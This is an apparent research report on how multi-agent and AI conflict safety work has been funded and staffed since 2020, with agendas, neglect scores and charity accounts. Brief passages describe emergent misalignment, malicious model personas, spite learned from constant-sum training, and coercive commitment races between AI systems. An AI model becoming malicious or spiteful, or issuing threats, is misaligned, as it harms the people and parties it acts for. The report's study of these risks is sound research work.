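# Funding and staffing of multi-agent and AI conflict safety research since 2020

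## What was called neglected around 2020, and how neglect is measured

AI safety is research on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of its early technical work studied a simple case, in which one person or organisation gives a task to one AI system. Getting the system to do what its owner wants is the problem of *alignment*. *Multi-agent safety* deals with harms that arise from the interaction of several AI systems rather than from faults in one. In 2020, three long papers by separate groups of researchers argued, with varying force, that work on AI had underexplored the problems between systems, and two of them made this criticism of safety and alignment research in particular. Multi-agent safety has since received money and staff. Whether these have been enough depends on what those researchers thought was missing and on which work is counted.

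### Two purchasing agents

Suppose two rival manufacturers each use an AI agent, a system that completes tasks on its own, to buy a scarce component. Each firm tells its agent to keep the production line running at the lowest cost. The supplier cannot serve everyone at once, but it sells priority for $1 million. If both agents wait their turn, each firm suffers a short delay that costs it $1 million. If both pay, neither gets ahead, so each firm bears both the delay and the fee. If only one pays, its firm gets the parts on time and wins enough of the rival's customers to cover the fee, while the rival has to stop production and loses $3 million.

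| Losses in $ million (first firm, second firm) | Second agent waits | Second agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| First agent waits | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| First agent pays | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Each firm loses less if its agent pays, whatever the other agent does. If the other agent doesn't pay, paying cuts the loss from $1 million to nothing, and if it does, from $3 million to $2 million. So both agents pay, and each firm loses $2 million, when each would have lost only $1 million if neither had paid. Neither agent has disobeyed or malfunctioned, and an engineer who tested either one alone would find nothing to repair. Making the agents more obedient would not help, because obedience led them both to pay. A solution would have to change how the agents interact, for example through a promise that each could trust or a different rule at the supplier.

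The story is invented, but the numbers are the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs that Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses to introduce the subject. The paper treats the game as one kind of *social dilemma*. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. A game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) is positive. For the purchasing agents both equal 1, so each has a reason to pay to get ahead and a separate reason to pay to avoid falling behind.

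### The broad area and the narrow one

In a variation of this story, one agent announces that it will buy the supplier's whole stock, at a loss to its own firm, unless the rival abandons a market. If the rival's agent has already bound itself never to give in, and the first agent has bound itself to act, both firms take a heavy loss. This resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. In Clifton's version, a player who swerves alone loses 1, and each loses 10 in a crash. A driver who is first to visibly throw out the steering wheel wins. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit first, a dynamic known as a commitment race.

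*AI conflict research* is the part of multi-agent safety that studies threats, failed bargaining and costly fights between AI systems or between the parties they act for. Most of Clifton's agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in January 2020, is about these problems. His term, "cooperation failures", covers destructive conflict, coercion and long-lasting social dilemmas among actors who have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

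The agenda's framework comes from the study of war. Fighting is wasteful, so two rational parties should prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result of the fight. The political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why they may still fail to reach one: they may be unable to commit credibly to its terms, they may have private information that they have an incentive to misrepresent, or the thing in dispute may be indivisible. Clifton discounts indivisibility, using an argument from Robert Powell. Suppose a territory is worth d to each of two countries, the first would win a war with probability p, and each would lose c by fighting. Fighting gives them pd − c and (1 − p)d − c on average. If both trust a war simulator, they can let one simulated war decide who gets the whole territory. Their average payoffs are then pd and (1 − p)d, so each is better off by c without dividing the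 territory. That leaves commitment and information, where Clifton expects machines to differ from people because AI systems may be able to bind themselves, rewrite themselves or build successors, and model one another in ways that people cannot. The same abilities could make promises more reliable or threats more dangerous.

Conflict is one of several risks listed in the *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 call for grant applications from the charity Cooperative AI Foundation and several partners. It also lists collusion, destabilising dynamics, emergent agency (a group of systems behaving as an agent in its own right) and new kinds of security weakness. The call targets *multi-principal* settings, where the interacting agents act for different people or organisations, as the purchasing agents do. A company that runs a team of its own agents has a multi-agent system with only one principal.

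A third label, *cooperative AI*, overlaps with both areas. It covers research on making AI systems better at cooperating with each other and with people. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed it as a field and listed the skills it should build: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and designing institutions. Only some of this work is safety research. An agent that plays a cooperative card game well has become more capable but may not have become safer, because, as the paper warns, cooperative skill can be used to exclude outsiders and is closely related to the skill of coercing them. The labels affect how funding is counted. A grant to study how trading algorithms destabilise a market belongs to multi-agent safety but hardly to AI conflict research, and a total for "cooperative AI" will include work that belongs to neither.

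### Who claimed neglect, and on what grounds

Clifton's claim was the most modest. He granted that multi-agent AI was not a new field and that machine learning researchers were taking more interest in cooperation. But he saw "unexplored avenues", including how agents could use their transparency to one another and how different multi-agent training methods affect systems' later behavior. He also described as little discussed the idea of *surrogate goals*, which would deflect threats by giving an agent a decoy goal for them to target. He based his case for this work more on the stakes than on how many people were already doing it, because the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the power of the parties.

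In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, published in June 2020, Critch and Krueger classified situations by how many people delegate to how many AI systems, from "single/single" to "multi/multi". They wrote that the technical work people cited as relevant to catastrophic risk had focused primarily on single/single delegation. They thought this focus understandable, because the single/single case is simpler and was still unsolved. But they expected it to give way to situations with more people and more systems, which they called the multiplicity thesis. Once a powerful system works for one owner, they argued, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories will have reason to reproduce it.

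Critch and Krueger acknowledged that preparing in advance for a world with many AI systems may not be necessary, since people have coordinated on technology before without such technical preparation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As counterexamples, they gave the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing firms' trading algorithms, and the First World War, when military technology advanced faster than the strategy of the people using it. They did not predict which precedent would hold, but made the value judgement that it is wise to work on multi/multi problems, which involve many people and many AI systems, before the world needs the answers. Yet only four of the 29 research directions in their agenda concern such problems, while twelve concern one person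 and one system, which may reflect how little multi/multi work there was to build on.

Dafoe and colleagues gave two reasons for calling this research neglected. The first, a conceptual one, was that alignment research deals with "vertical" problems, in which a human has authority over a machine, while cooperation between agents with different principals is "horizontal", and nobody's preferences automatically prevail. Alignment researchers therefore gave relatively low priority to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

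Their second ground was the only measurement among these claims. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers into those about common interest, mixed motives and pure conflict, then compared how often different fields cited each kind. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (where a system learns from rewards by trial and error), around 10 to 15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, against 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Games of pure conflict are rare among possible games, but two-player versions are mathematically convenient, which may explain their popularity. The result shows that machine learning favours games with no chance to cooperate more than the other fields do, though at least 85% of its citations to multi-agent work still went to other papers. They called the keywords a rough proxy,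 and they did not sort papers by relevance to safety.

### Critch's scores

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published in November 2020, Andrew Critch scored ten research areas for their bearing on *existential safety*, by which he meant preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. He gave each area five scores out of 10, based on his own view. They rate how helpful new contributions to the area are likely to be, how much a researcher who cares about existential safety would learn from it, and how neglected it was in 2015, was in 2020, and was forecast to be in 2030.

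| Research area | Simplest setting | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | One AI | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agency) | One AI | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Several AIs | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | One person, one AI | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
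| Side-effect minimisation | One person, one AI | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | One person, one AI | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | One person, one AI | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Several people, one AI | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Several people, one AI | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Several people, several AIs | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

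Readers of the agendas may be surprised by the table's third row, where Critch judged multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems together, only moderately neglected in 2020 and expected it not to be neglected at all by 2030. He wrote that the field had "picked up a lot" since 2015 and would keep growing, because agents that train against each other give one another a useful series of lessons. He did not expect its researchers to become more civic-minded. He gave the field a 2 for helpfulness because he thought it would most likely be used to help companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. He made a partial exception for projects that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since these might prevent destructive conflict between fleets, though he worried that machines which cooperate well might do so at the expense of people.

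The forecast of 0 is therefore about a technique and does not mean that multi-agent safety would be well supplied by 2030. Critch thought other areas would still need people. He guessed that about half the world's progress in agent foundations came from one small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expected computational social choice to become more popular as pressure grew on technology companies to make decisions for whole societies, but judged it far from ready for that job. He called technical work on accountability very small.

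Critch defined neglect by comparing the technical progress an area had made with the progress he thought it needed, and said explicitly that he was not measuring "buzz". He called the scores entirely subjective and had formed them with essentially no deference to other researchers. He gave human-robot interaction 5, 4 and 3 because he wanted most of machine learning to move into it, but added that a reader who cared only about the size of the field should use something like 4, 3 and 2. For AI conflict research, the serious limit is that the table covers only topics that already had groups of people working on them and writing up results. A problem too neglected to have a research community therefore could not receive a score, and bargaining and threats between AI systems have no row of their own.

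Readers disputed the post's priorities more than its numbers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in the comments that once people can align one system with one owner, firms and governments can use the same methods, and AI systems that represent individuals can take part in markets and democracies. He asked what would be left for technical research. He considered better institutions extremely important but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to build them. Critch later replied that strengthening everyone's individual agency does not automatically make a society healthier and might hasten a destructive outcome. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, was undecided. She thought the answer depended on how fast each kind of alignment would progress by default, how hard each was, and whether the social kind could advance at all before the single-system kind.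 Another commenter, Sammy Martin, asked why one should rely entirely on single-system alignment when the social kind was relatively neglected. Christiano answered that he was trying to understand why the social kind should matter more even before anyone considered neglect. That seems right, because neglect is a reason to work on a problem only if the problem is worth solving and technical work can help.

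### The case that the field was already large

Multi-agent research already had a long history by 2020, which was an obvious objection to calling it neglected. Most of the evidence for this objection came from the people who called for more work. Dafoe and colleagues traced the research back to simulations in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers turned to markets, auctions, disaster response and negotiation in the 1990s and early 2000s, and later expanded into social norms, joint decision-making and teams of robots. In 1997, Sarit Kraus urged her colleagues to study mixed-motive situations as well as shared goals. On the commercial side, some of the best-known achievements in AI, in Go, poker and StarCraft, were multi-agent results. By 2020 researchers were also moving, apparently without prompting from safety funders, towards cooperative games such as Hanabi and mixed-motive problems such as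 alliances and tax policy.

The reply was that little of this work concerned safety. Research on getting robots to work as a team, or a program to win at poker, does not show how to stop two powerful systems with different owners from carrying out threats against each other. Martin, commenting on Critch's post, described the existing research that combined social choice theory with multi-agent learning as "sparse and very exploratory". The reply is plausible, but it rested on the judgement of people who knew the literature, not on a count of safety papers. The two kinds of work are also hard to separate. Dafoe and colleagues pointed out that a method from poker research had later improved the performance of algorithms in mixed-motive games, so some of the wider multi-agent research was unintentionally useful for safety.

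In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners still expected market forces to deal with some multi-agent problems and others to "fall through the gaps". In practice, the difference is who would pay for the work. A company has a strong reason to make its own agents work together, but less reason to pay for protection against harms that its agents and a competitor's cause jointly and that fall on somebody else.

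### Money, people and output

A problem is neglected when it receives too few resources for its importance. Critch compares progress with need, while the Cooperative AI Foundation asks of each possible project, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" These two tests can give different answers about the same field. If industry funds a field well, the foundation would expect the work to be done anyway, but progress may still fall far short of what Critch would want. No one can observe "too few" directly, so any assessment has to rely on broadly three things that can be counted.

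Funding is the easiest measure of neglect to find and probably the easiest to misread. Totals can count the same dollar twice, once when a foundation gives it to a charity and again when the charity passes it to a university. They may omit work that a company finances from its general research budget. They also depend heavily on labels, since a project may start being called "cooperative" or "multi-agent" when a funder begins paying for it. A given sum buys different amounts of research, because a theorist needs a salary, while someone who runs experiments on hundreds of interacting agents needs computing power as well.

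Counting people avoids some of this, because a person can do only so much in a week, whatever the salary. But a list of names can overstate how much research is being done. Ten academics who each spend a fifth of their time on a subject make two *full-time equivalents*, the unit in which two half-time people count as one. An organisation's web page may list trustees, advisers and affiliates alongside its employees, and some of the employees will manage grants or events rather than do research. At a large company, it can be hard to tell whether someone who studies interacting agents is working on safety or on the next product, and they may be doing both.

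Output, meaning papers, software, test environments and methods that others adopt, comes closest to what funders want, but it often arrives years after the grant. A raw count of papers would also have shown multi-agent research booming in 2020, which is the objection raised in the previous section. Narrower counts need a rule for which papers to include, and keyword rules are crude, as the citation analysis by Dafoe and colleagues illustrates. Some of the most useful results may be a single paper or unpublished advice to a company. Neglect can also get worse while output rises, if firms deploy interacting agents faster than researchers learn to make them safe.

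All three measures record what happened, not what would have happened without the grant (the *counterfactual*). If a professor would have done the same study with other money, the grant raises the field's total but adds little or no research.

### Promised, received, spent and kept

Funding figures can also mislead because announcements and budgets use different quantities. A *commitment* is a sum that a funder promises to pay, often in yearly instalments. *Income* is what the recipient has received, *spending* is what it has paid out, including salaries and grants, and *reserves* are what it has left. In an invented example, a funder promises a charity $10 million over five years, at $2 million a year. The charity hires slowly at first, and in the third year the funder pays only half of the instalment.

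| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Spending | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Reserves at year end | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | |

After three years, a newspaper could truthfully call this a $10 million charity, although it has received $5 million and spent $4.4 million, some of it on rent and administration. Adding the commitment to the spending would count the same money twice. The yearly figures, unlike the last column, also show that the charity now spends twice its income and has reserves for less than four months at that rate.

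An *endowment*, in the strict sense, is capital that a charity invests so that it can live on the returns, but people often use the word loosely for any large founding gift. The Cooperative AI Foundation does so on its website, where it calls the $15 million behind it a "philanthropic commitment" in one place and a "philanthropic endowment" in another. The two meanings imply very different budgets. Fifteen million dollars invested at a 4% return yields $600,000 a year indefinitely, while a charity that spent the same sum over ten years would have $1.5 million a year until the money ran out.

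## The Center on Long-Term Risk: budget, staff and research focus, 2020 to 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk, the London charity that published Clifton's agenda, works to reduce *s-risks*, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its staff think such outcomes would most likely involve transformative AI, and for several years they focused most of their research on preventing AI systems from entering catastrophic conflicts. Its accounts therefore give some idea of what AI conflict research costs, although they include surprisingly high spending on an office.

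According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, volunteers ran the center without any expenses in 2013, and it spent $28,422 in 2014. In 2020 and 2021 it was still a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity. Its budgets for those years are in Swiss francs, and the detailed financial reports are the foundation's. The center's operations moved to an independent UK charity at the end of 2021. Audited figures for the center alone begin with that charity, too late to show whether the 2020 agendas brought the center more money or staff.

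### Three sets of accounts

The totals below come from the *Financial history* of the center published by the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The first row of employee numbers comes from Open Charities' *Center on Long-Term Risk*, a copy of the data in the commission's register. The other rows come from the center's audited accounts.

| Period ending 31 December | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
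|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£ million) | 3.38 | 3.04 | 2.31 |
| Spending (£ million) | 1.72 | 2.01 | 2.36 |
| Staff costs within spending (£ million) | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Cash at the end of the period (£ million) | 0.91 | 2.07 | 2.52 |
| Employees, as registered | 15 | 13 | 17 |
| Employees, pro rata for part-time staff | 9 | 12.7 | 17 |

The first column covers almost 18 months because the Center on Long-Term Risk's first *Annual report and financial statements* starts at the charity's registration on 7 July 2021. The charity seems to have recorded little financial activity before the operations moved that December, so the column probably reflects closer to 12 months of activity than 18.

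The registered employee numbers show an apparent dip in 2023 and a recovery in 2024, but they mix two counting methods. The 15 for 2022 is a headcount. The center's 2023 accounts give 9 for the same period on a pro rata basis, which makes the trend a steady rise. The staff bill doesn't fit that trend. It fell by 9% in 2024 while the average number of employees supposedly rose by a third, so the average cost per employee fell from £74,000 to about £50,000. The number earning £60,000 or more fell from nine to five. The trustees mention temporary contracts that ended in late 2024, which may explain part of the gap. The staff bill is probably the safer guide, and it stayed close to £900,000 throughout. It also covers people who run the office, events and fellowships, so the number of full-time researchers was smaller than any of these figures.

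The center filed each set of accounts on 30 or 31 October, ten months after the year ended, according to the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. Audited figures for 2025 should therefore appear at the end of October 2026, and until then the budget is the best guide to that year.

### The shortfall of 2023

On 8 December 2022, Stefan Torges, who ran operations at the Center on Long-Term Risk, announced a funding shortfall in *Center on Long-Term Risk: 2023 Fundraiser* (Torges, 2022). He attributed it to "recent events", probably the collapse a month earlier of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become a large donor to AI safety. The center cut its original 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts, to make its money last six months. It asked donors for at least $750,000.

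The 30% cut was to a plan, not to the previous year's spending. The center's *Budget* for 2022 totaled £1.95 million, excluding money set aside for grants to others, and its *Budget* for 2023 totaled £1.83 million, only 6% less. Some individual lines fell much more. Gross salaries fell by a third, from £1,068,070 to £718,366, travel fell from £68,200 to £12,500, and events and outside researchers fell to zero. Rent more than doubled to £365,000.

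The center's accounts alone give little sign of a crisis. It ended 2022 with a surplus of £1.65 million and added another £1.04 million in 2023, the year of the supposed shortage. This is partly because the charity spent £567,354 on improvements to its London office during its first period, and these counted as an asset and so remained in the surplus. At the end of 2022 the center had £914,356 in the bank. Subtracting debts and money reserved for grants left about £690,000, or roughly five months of the 2023 budget without depreciation (the yearly write-down of such assets, which uses no cash). The center was aiming for six months.

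The Center on Long-Term Risk's appeal then succeeded. *CLR Fundraiser 2022* (2022) lists 19 supporters, including anonymous donors who gave $1,000,000 and €387,000. Either the larger gift alone or the two together would have met the minimum goal. The center's cash more than doubled during 2023, and it spent £937,419 on staff, compared with the £809,000 or so allowed by its reduced budget.

The funding shortfall was real when Torges announced it, but it ended within a year. In his review of 2023, Clifton wrote that uncertainty about funding had kept the center from immediately replacing the staff who ran its programmes for newcomers, and that progress on those programmes had been slow. Three people left that year and two joined. The center also replaced its group of lead researchers with a single executive director, Clifton.

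### What a year cost

The center's short *Budget* for 2024 gives a "budgeted" figure of £2.97 million and a "median" figure of £2.26 million, which seems to be its central forecast. The budgeted figure includes £1.70 million for employees, £324,406 for the office and £200,000 for computing power, which the center's researchers needed to run experiments on language models. Both totals include some costs that EAF expected to pay on the center's behalf. The center's full *Budget* for 2024 excludes those costs, so it is more comparable with the center's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024).

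| UK charity, 2024 (£ thousand) | Median forecast | Budgeted | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, national insurance and pensions | 1,191 | 1,624 | 857 |
| Rent, energy, cleaning and maintenance | 307 | 307 | 602 |
| Restoring the old office for the landlord | – | – | 115 |
| Depreciation | 158 | 158 | 282 |
| Computing power and online workers | 100 | 200 | no separate line |
| Events | 52 | 92 | no separate line |
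| Travel and accommodation | 87 | 132 | 77 |
| Grants and scholarships | 3 | 5 | 137 |
| Everything else | 275 | 357 | 285 |
| Total | 2,173 | 2,875 | 2,356 |

The center's total spending was between its two forecasts, but little else went as planned. It gave up its office at the end of 2024 and wrote off the remaining value of improvements it had paid for less than three years earlier. Rent and maintenance, the landlord's repairs and the write-offs on the building and furniture came to about £994,000, or 42% of all spending, while staff accounted for 36%. Total spending rose by almost £350,000 from 2023 to 2024, but the center paid its staff £81,000 less, so the increase in the Charity Commission's totals does not indicate growth in research.

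A lack of money doesn't seem to have limited hiring in 2024. Income was £2.31 million, close to the median forecast of £2.30 million, but staff costs were 28% below the accompanying forecast. The center finished the year with £2.5 million in cash. In a comment on Clifton's review, a reader had asked whether a lack of suitable people was the main bottleneck, since the 2023 fellowship had drawn more good applicants than expected. The reply was that talent and funding were both important constraints on work to reduce s-risks. The center's 2024 accounts suggest that it was limited more by a lack of suitable people, or perhaps by caution about hiring during a change of leadership, than by funding, so a further donation that year would not necessarily have paid for more research.

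The center's *2025 Budget* sets expenses at £1,496,017 excluding depreciation, less than in 2024. This includes £721,104 for gross salaries, £153,031 for computing power and online workers, and £138,240 for rent, which is also lower than in 2024. The simplified version of the *2025 Budget* puts all employee costs at £879,816, or 59% of the total. Most of the fall in expenses is therefore due to lower office costs, and planned staffing is much the same. The center also expected income of £1.97 million, leaving a surplus of almost £480,000.

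### Donors and the CLR Fund

The center's institutional donors include Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Community Foundation Ireland and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss funder that also supports the Cooperative AI Foundation. Individuals also give, but grants made up £2.09 million of the £2.27 million in donations the center received in 2024. In the Longterm Wiki database, *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* lists $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for 2025, with the investor Jaan Tallinn as the source.

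Much of the early income came from *related parties*, people or organisations with close ties to a charity. They gave £2.73 million in the first period, 81% of all income. Their share fell to 54% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. The center may have come to depend less on a few insiders, but the accounts don't identify the related parties. EAF, an affiliate, also collected gifts from other donors and passed them on, so some of the related-party money may have come from ordinary supporters. EAF began to close down in 2024 and stopped operating in 2025, which should make the center's income easier to trace.

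The center also funds outside research on its priorities through the CLR Fund. In the first accounting period it recommended nine grants worth $304,350, all of which EAF paid. In 2023 the UK charity made three grants totaling £31,533, and EAF paid four more totaling £63,900. The trustees report three grants in 2024 totaling £128,874, and another four through EAF totaling £9,724. The total for all these grants is a little under £500,000, at about $1.25 to the pound. The center's total spending already includes the grants it paid directly. One grant bought an academic out of teaching to spend more time on cooperative AI, one paid for a former fellow's master's degree, and another covered living expenses for an independent project on bargaining. The sums are small, but in a field with so few people, giving one academic more time for research could matter quite a lot.

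### New leaders and a smaller fellowship

Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025 and took an advisory role that included research. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor became research director. Taylor left in August, after about half a year, and Niels Warncke now leads the experimental research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes a year of "significant transition", in which staff maintained the essential programmes for newcomers and gave the rest low priority.

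The summer fellowship, a two-month research project with a mentor, also shrank. It took ten fellows in 2023 and ten in 2024, but four in 2025, despite a record number of applications. The center says it deliberately chose a small group to keep the mentoring good and the bar for entry high. It later hired one of the four, Daniel Tan. The smaller group was a reasonable choice for an organisation that had just lost staff, but the fellowship is one of the few ways into this field.

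In December 2025 the center asked donors for $400,000 (about £300,000), a fifth of its 2025 budget. The money was for expansion and for keeping a year's spending in reserve, not for another emergency. For 2026, the center planned to hire one to three experimental researchers, a researcher to study when interventions are safe to use, and a community coordinator, and to pay for more computing power. By October 2026 it had not put a 2026 budget on its transparency page, so it is unclear how much of this expansion it could afford.

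### From causes of conflict to model personas

In 2022 the center's largest team was the Causes of Conflict Research Group, led by Clifton. Other staff studied how to reduce suffering in the long-term future more generally, or worked on *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. This is the idea that in a vast universe, one's own choices are evidence about what similar agents far away will choose. By 2023 the conflict work included commitment races, surrogate goals, traits that make AI systems prone to conflict, and tests of how language models behave in situations where they could cooperate. The center kept most of its work on commitment races private. Clifton admitted that the team had built up "research debt" and promised to turn internal findings into documents that other people could use, above all a manual for those who oversee advanced AI systems.

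In 2025 the center reorganised its research into three agendas. Two, on safe Pareto improvements and strategic readiness, continue the older theoretical work. The third grew out of experiments on language models.

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how parties bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. Suppose two AI systems would each lose 10 if their talks broke down and they fought. Before the talks, they agree to settle any breakdown with a limited contest that has the same winner but reduces each side's loss to 1. If they then bargain exactly as they would have anyway, a deal leaves them where they would have been, and in a breakdown each loses 9 less. But a less harmful fight might tempt one side to bargain more recklessly, so the agreement has to leave the bargaining itself unchanged. Surrogate goals are a special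 case, because a threat against a decoy does less harm if someone carries it out.

The center has started drafting policies that would make AI companies' systems more likely to use such agreements. Its researchers are also studying why advanced systems might not adopt them without help, and when efforts to promote them could backfire. The same agenda covers *acausal* safety, which concerns mistakes AI systems might make when they can't contact other agents and try to cooperate with them only by reasoning about what they will do.

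*Strategic readiness* is research on whether and when to intervene. A well-meant change to an AI system could make the worst outcomes more likely, and this research is meant to identify such cases before anyone acts on the other two agendas. Most of it isn't public.

The experimental agenda deals with *model personas*, the characters that a language model can take on, each with its own pattern of behavior. A model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behavior sometimes becomes malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment that center staff helped to discover. The center says it is interested in personas because they are a useful way to think about how training in one situation carries over to others, and because a malicious persona is an especially worrying failure for anyone concerned with s-risks. Unlike an AI system that merely has the wrong goals, a malicious one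 has a particular reason to cause suffering. Clifton had made a related argument in 2023 that even if developers don't fully succeed at alignment, they may be able to shape a system's character well enough to avoid outcomes worse than extinction.

The link to conflict is *spite*, a willingness to accept a loss in order to make others worse off. Spite can be added to the model of war in Clifton's agenda, where each of two countries loses c by fighting. Suppose each country values a loss of 1 to its rival as a gain of s to itself. Compared with a settlement that matches the war's expected result, a country that fights loses c but values its rival's loss at sc, so its net loss is c(1 − s). Without spite, s is 0 and the net loss is c. If s is 1 for both countries, both are indifferent between fighting and that settlement, and if s is above 1, both prefer fighting to any settlement on offer. A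 trusted simulator or binding promise would not help them, because the problem is no longer information or commitment.

Center staff have tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, become spiteful in other settings. Such training could produce spite by accident because these games reward an agent that aims to make its opponent lose as much as they reward one that aims to win. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, a research charity, gave grants for this work, which the center had not published at the time of its 2025 review.

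### How much is still AI conflict research

In its reviews of both 2023 and 2025, the center says that its research "primarily involves" reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems. But the major research projects its trustees named for 2025 were work on language models (either personas or the automation of conceptual research) and work on when s-risk interventions help or harm. Neither is specifically about conflict between AI systems. Safe Pareto improvements weren't on the list, although the center later worked on them.

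The 2025 budget lists costs by type, not by agenda, so any estimate of spending on conflict research needs assumptions. If the £153,031 for computing power and online workers all went to personas, and the three agendas split everything else equally, including rent and administration, each equal share would be about £448,000. A strict count would include only safe Pareto improvements, which would be 30% of the budget. A generous count would add half of strategic readiness, because that work serves both of the other agendas, and half of the persona work, because it concerns spite. The total would then be about £970,000, or 65%.

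A range of 30% to 65% is wide, but a much narrower one would be hard to defend. Equal shares are a guess, and if safe Pareto improvements took only a fifth of the money left after computing costs, the strict count would fall to 18%. The generous count probably includes too much of the persona agenda, because most of the work the center describes under that heading concerns a single model that turns malicious after training, which falls outside multi-agent safety. The most likely share seems to be somewhat under half, or £500,000 to £700,000 a year. According to the trustees, conflict took up most of the research effort in 2023 and 2024.

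The 2026 hiring plans would lower the share further. All the experimental posts are for work on personas, the one conceptual post is for strategic readiness, and none is for safe Pareto improvements.

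## The Cooperative AI Foundation: the $15 million commitment and its use since 2021

Unlike the Center on Long-Term Risk, which mostly employs its own researchers, the Cooperative AI Foundation mostly funds researchers elsewhere. Both are British charities, but the foundation started with far more money. A commentary in *Nature* announced plans for it on 4 May 2021, backed by a $15 million commitment. By the end of 2024 the foundation had spent roughly a third of that amount. A shortage of applications does not seem to explain this, since in 2024 it received more than 350 applications for research grants and funded three.

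### One funder, three names

The $15 million came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which described itself on the Cooperative AI Foundation's first web page as a Swiss nonprofit that enables and coordinates research on improving the quality of life of future generations. It has since changed its name twice. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Cooperative AI Foundation* (2023) lists the donor as Polaris and includes the original name. The foundation's accounts list it as Polaris Ventures for 2023 and Macroscopic Ventures for 2024. A tally of the field's funding by donor could easily count this one funder as three. Macroscopic also supports the Center on Long-Term Risk, so both charities depend partly on the same source.

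The foundation's first web page named five prospective trustees: Allan Dafoe, first author on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield; Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic; and Ruairi Donnelly. The Charity Commission's *Trustees* page dates the earliest appointments to 30 June 2021, but the commission did not register the foundation as a charity until 12 December 2022.

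Grants began before the Cooperative AI Foundation registered as a charity. Its list of awards starts in 2021 with $500,000 for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and £166,370 for a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. The figures on the charity register start on 1 July 2022 and do not include the Oxford grant, so it must have been paid earlier. Totals based on the register therefore leave out the foundation's first year.

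### A commitment paid in instalments

The accounts show a commitment rather than a strict endowment, since the Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the foundation lists no endowment income in any year. Investments earned £4 in the first period, £924 in 2023 and nothing in 2024. The trustees keep the reserves in cash and do not use interest-bearing accounts. The foundation had £3.6 million in the bank at the start of 2024 and almost £4.0 million at the end. At 4% interest, this would have earned about £150,000 that year, nearly enough to fund another university project.

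The Cooperative AI Foundation receives the committed money in yearly instalments. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* records $3.0 million as that year's share of a four-year, $11.4 million commitment from Macroscopic. The 2023 report lists a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris. These are almost certainly the same commitment, since the two sums match at about $1.27 to the pound.

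The two sets of accounts mention only the $11.4 million and the website only the $15 million, so it isn't possible to establish how the figures relate. The arithmetic fits two readings almost equally well. The smaller sum may be what remained after earlier payments. The difference is $3.6 million, and the foundation recorded £2.42 million of donations (about $2.9 million) for the second half of 2022. Another $700,000 or so received before then would close the gap, and the four years would run from 2023 to 2026. Alternatively, the four years may have begun in 2022. The instalments up to 2024 would then total £6.73 million of the £8.95 million, leaving £2.2 million for 2025, about as much as in each of the earlier years.

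The $11.4 million was probably not in addition to the $15 million, because the foundation still gave its backing as $15 million in a spring 2026 job advertisement. The dates matter more for its future. On the first reading, it has an instalment for 2026. On the second, the four-year commitment ended in 2025, and the foundation would need a renewal or some unpaid part of the original sum.

### Income, spending and staff

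The main figures from the two sets of accounts are below. The first column covers only six months.

| £ thousand | July–December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2,424 | 1,971 | 2,368 |
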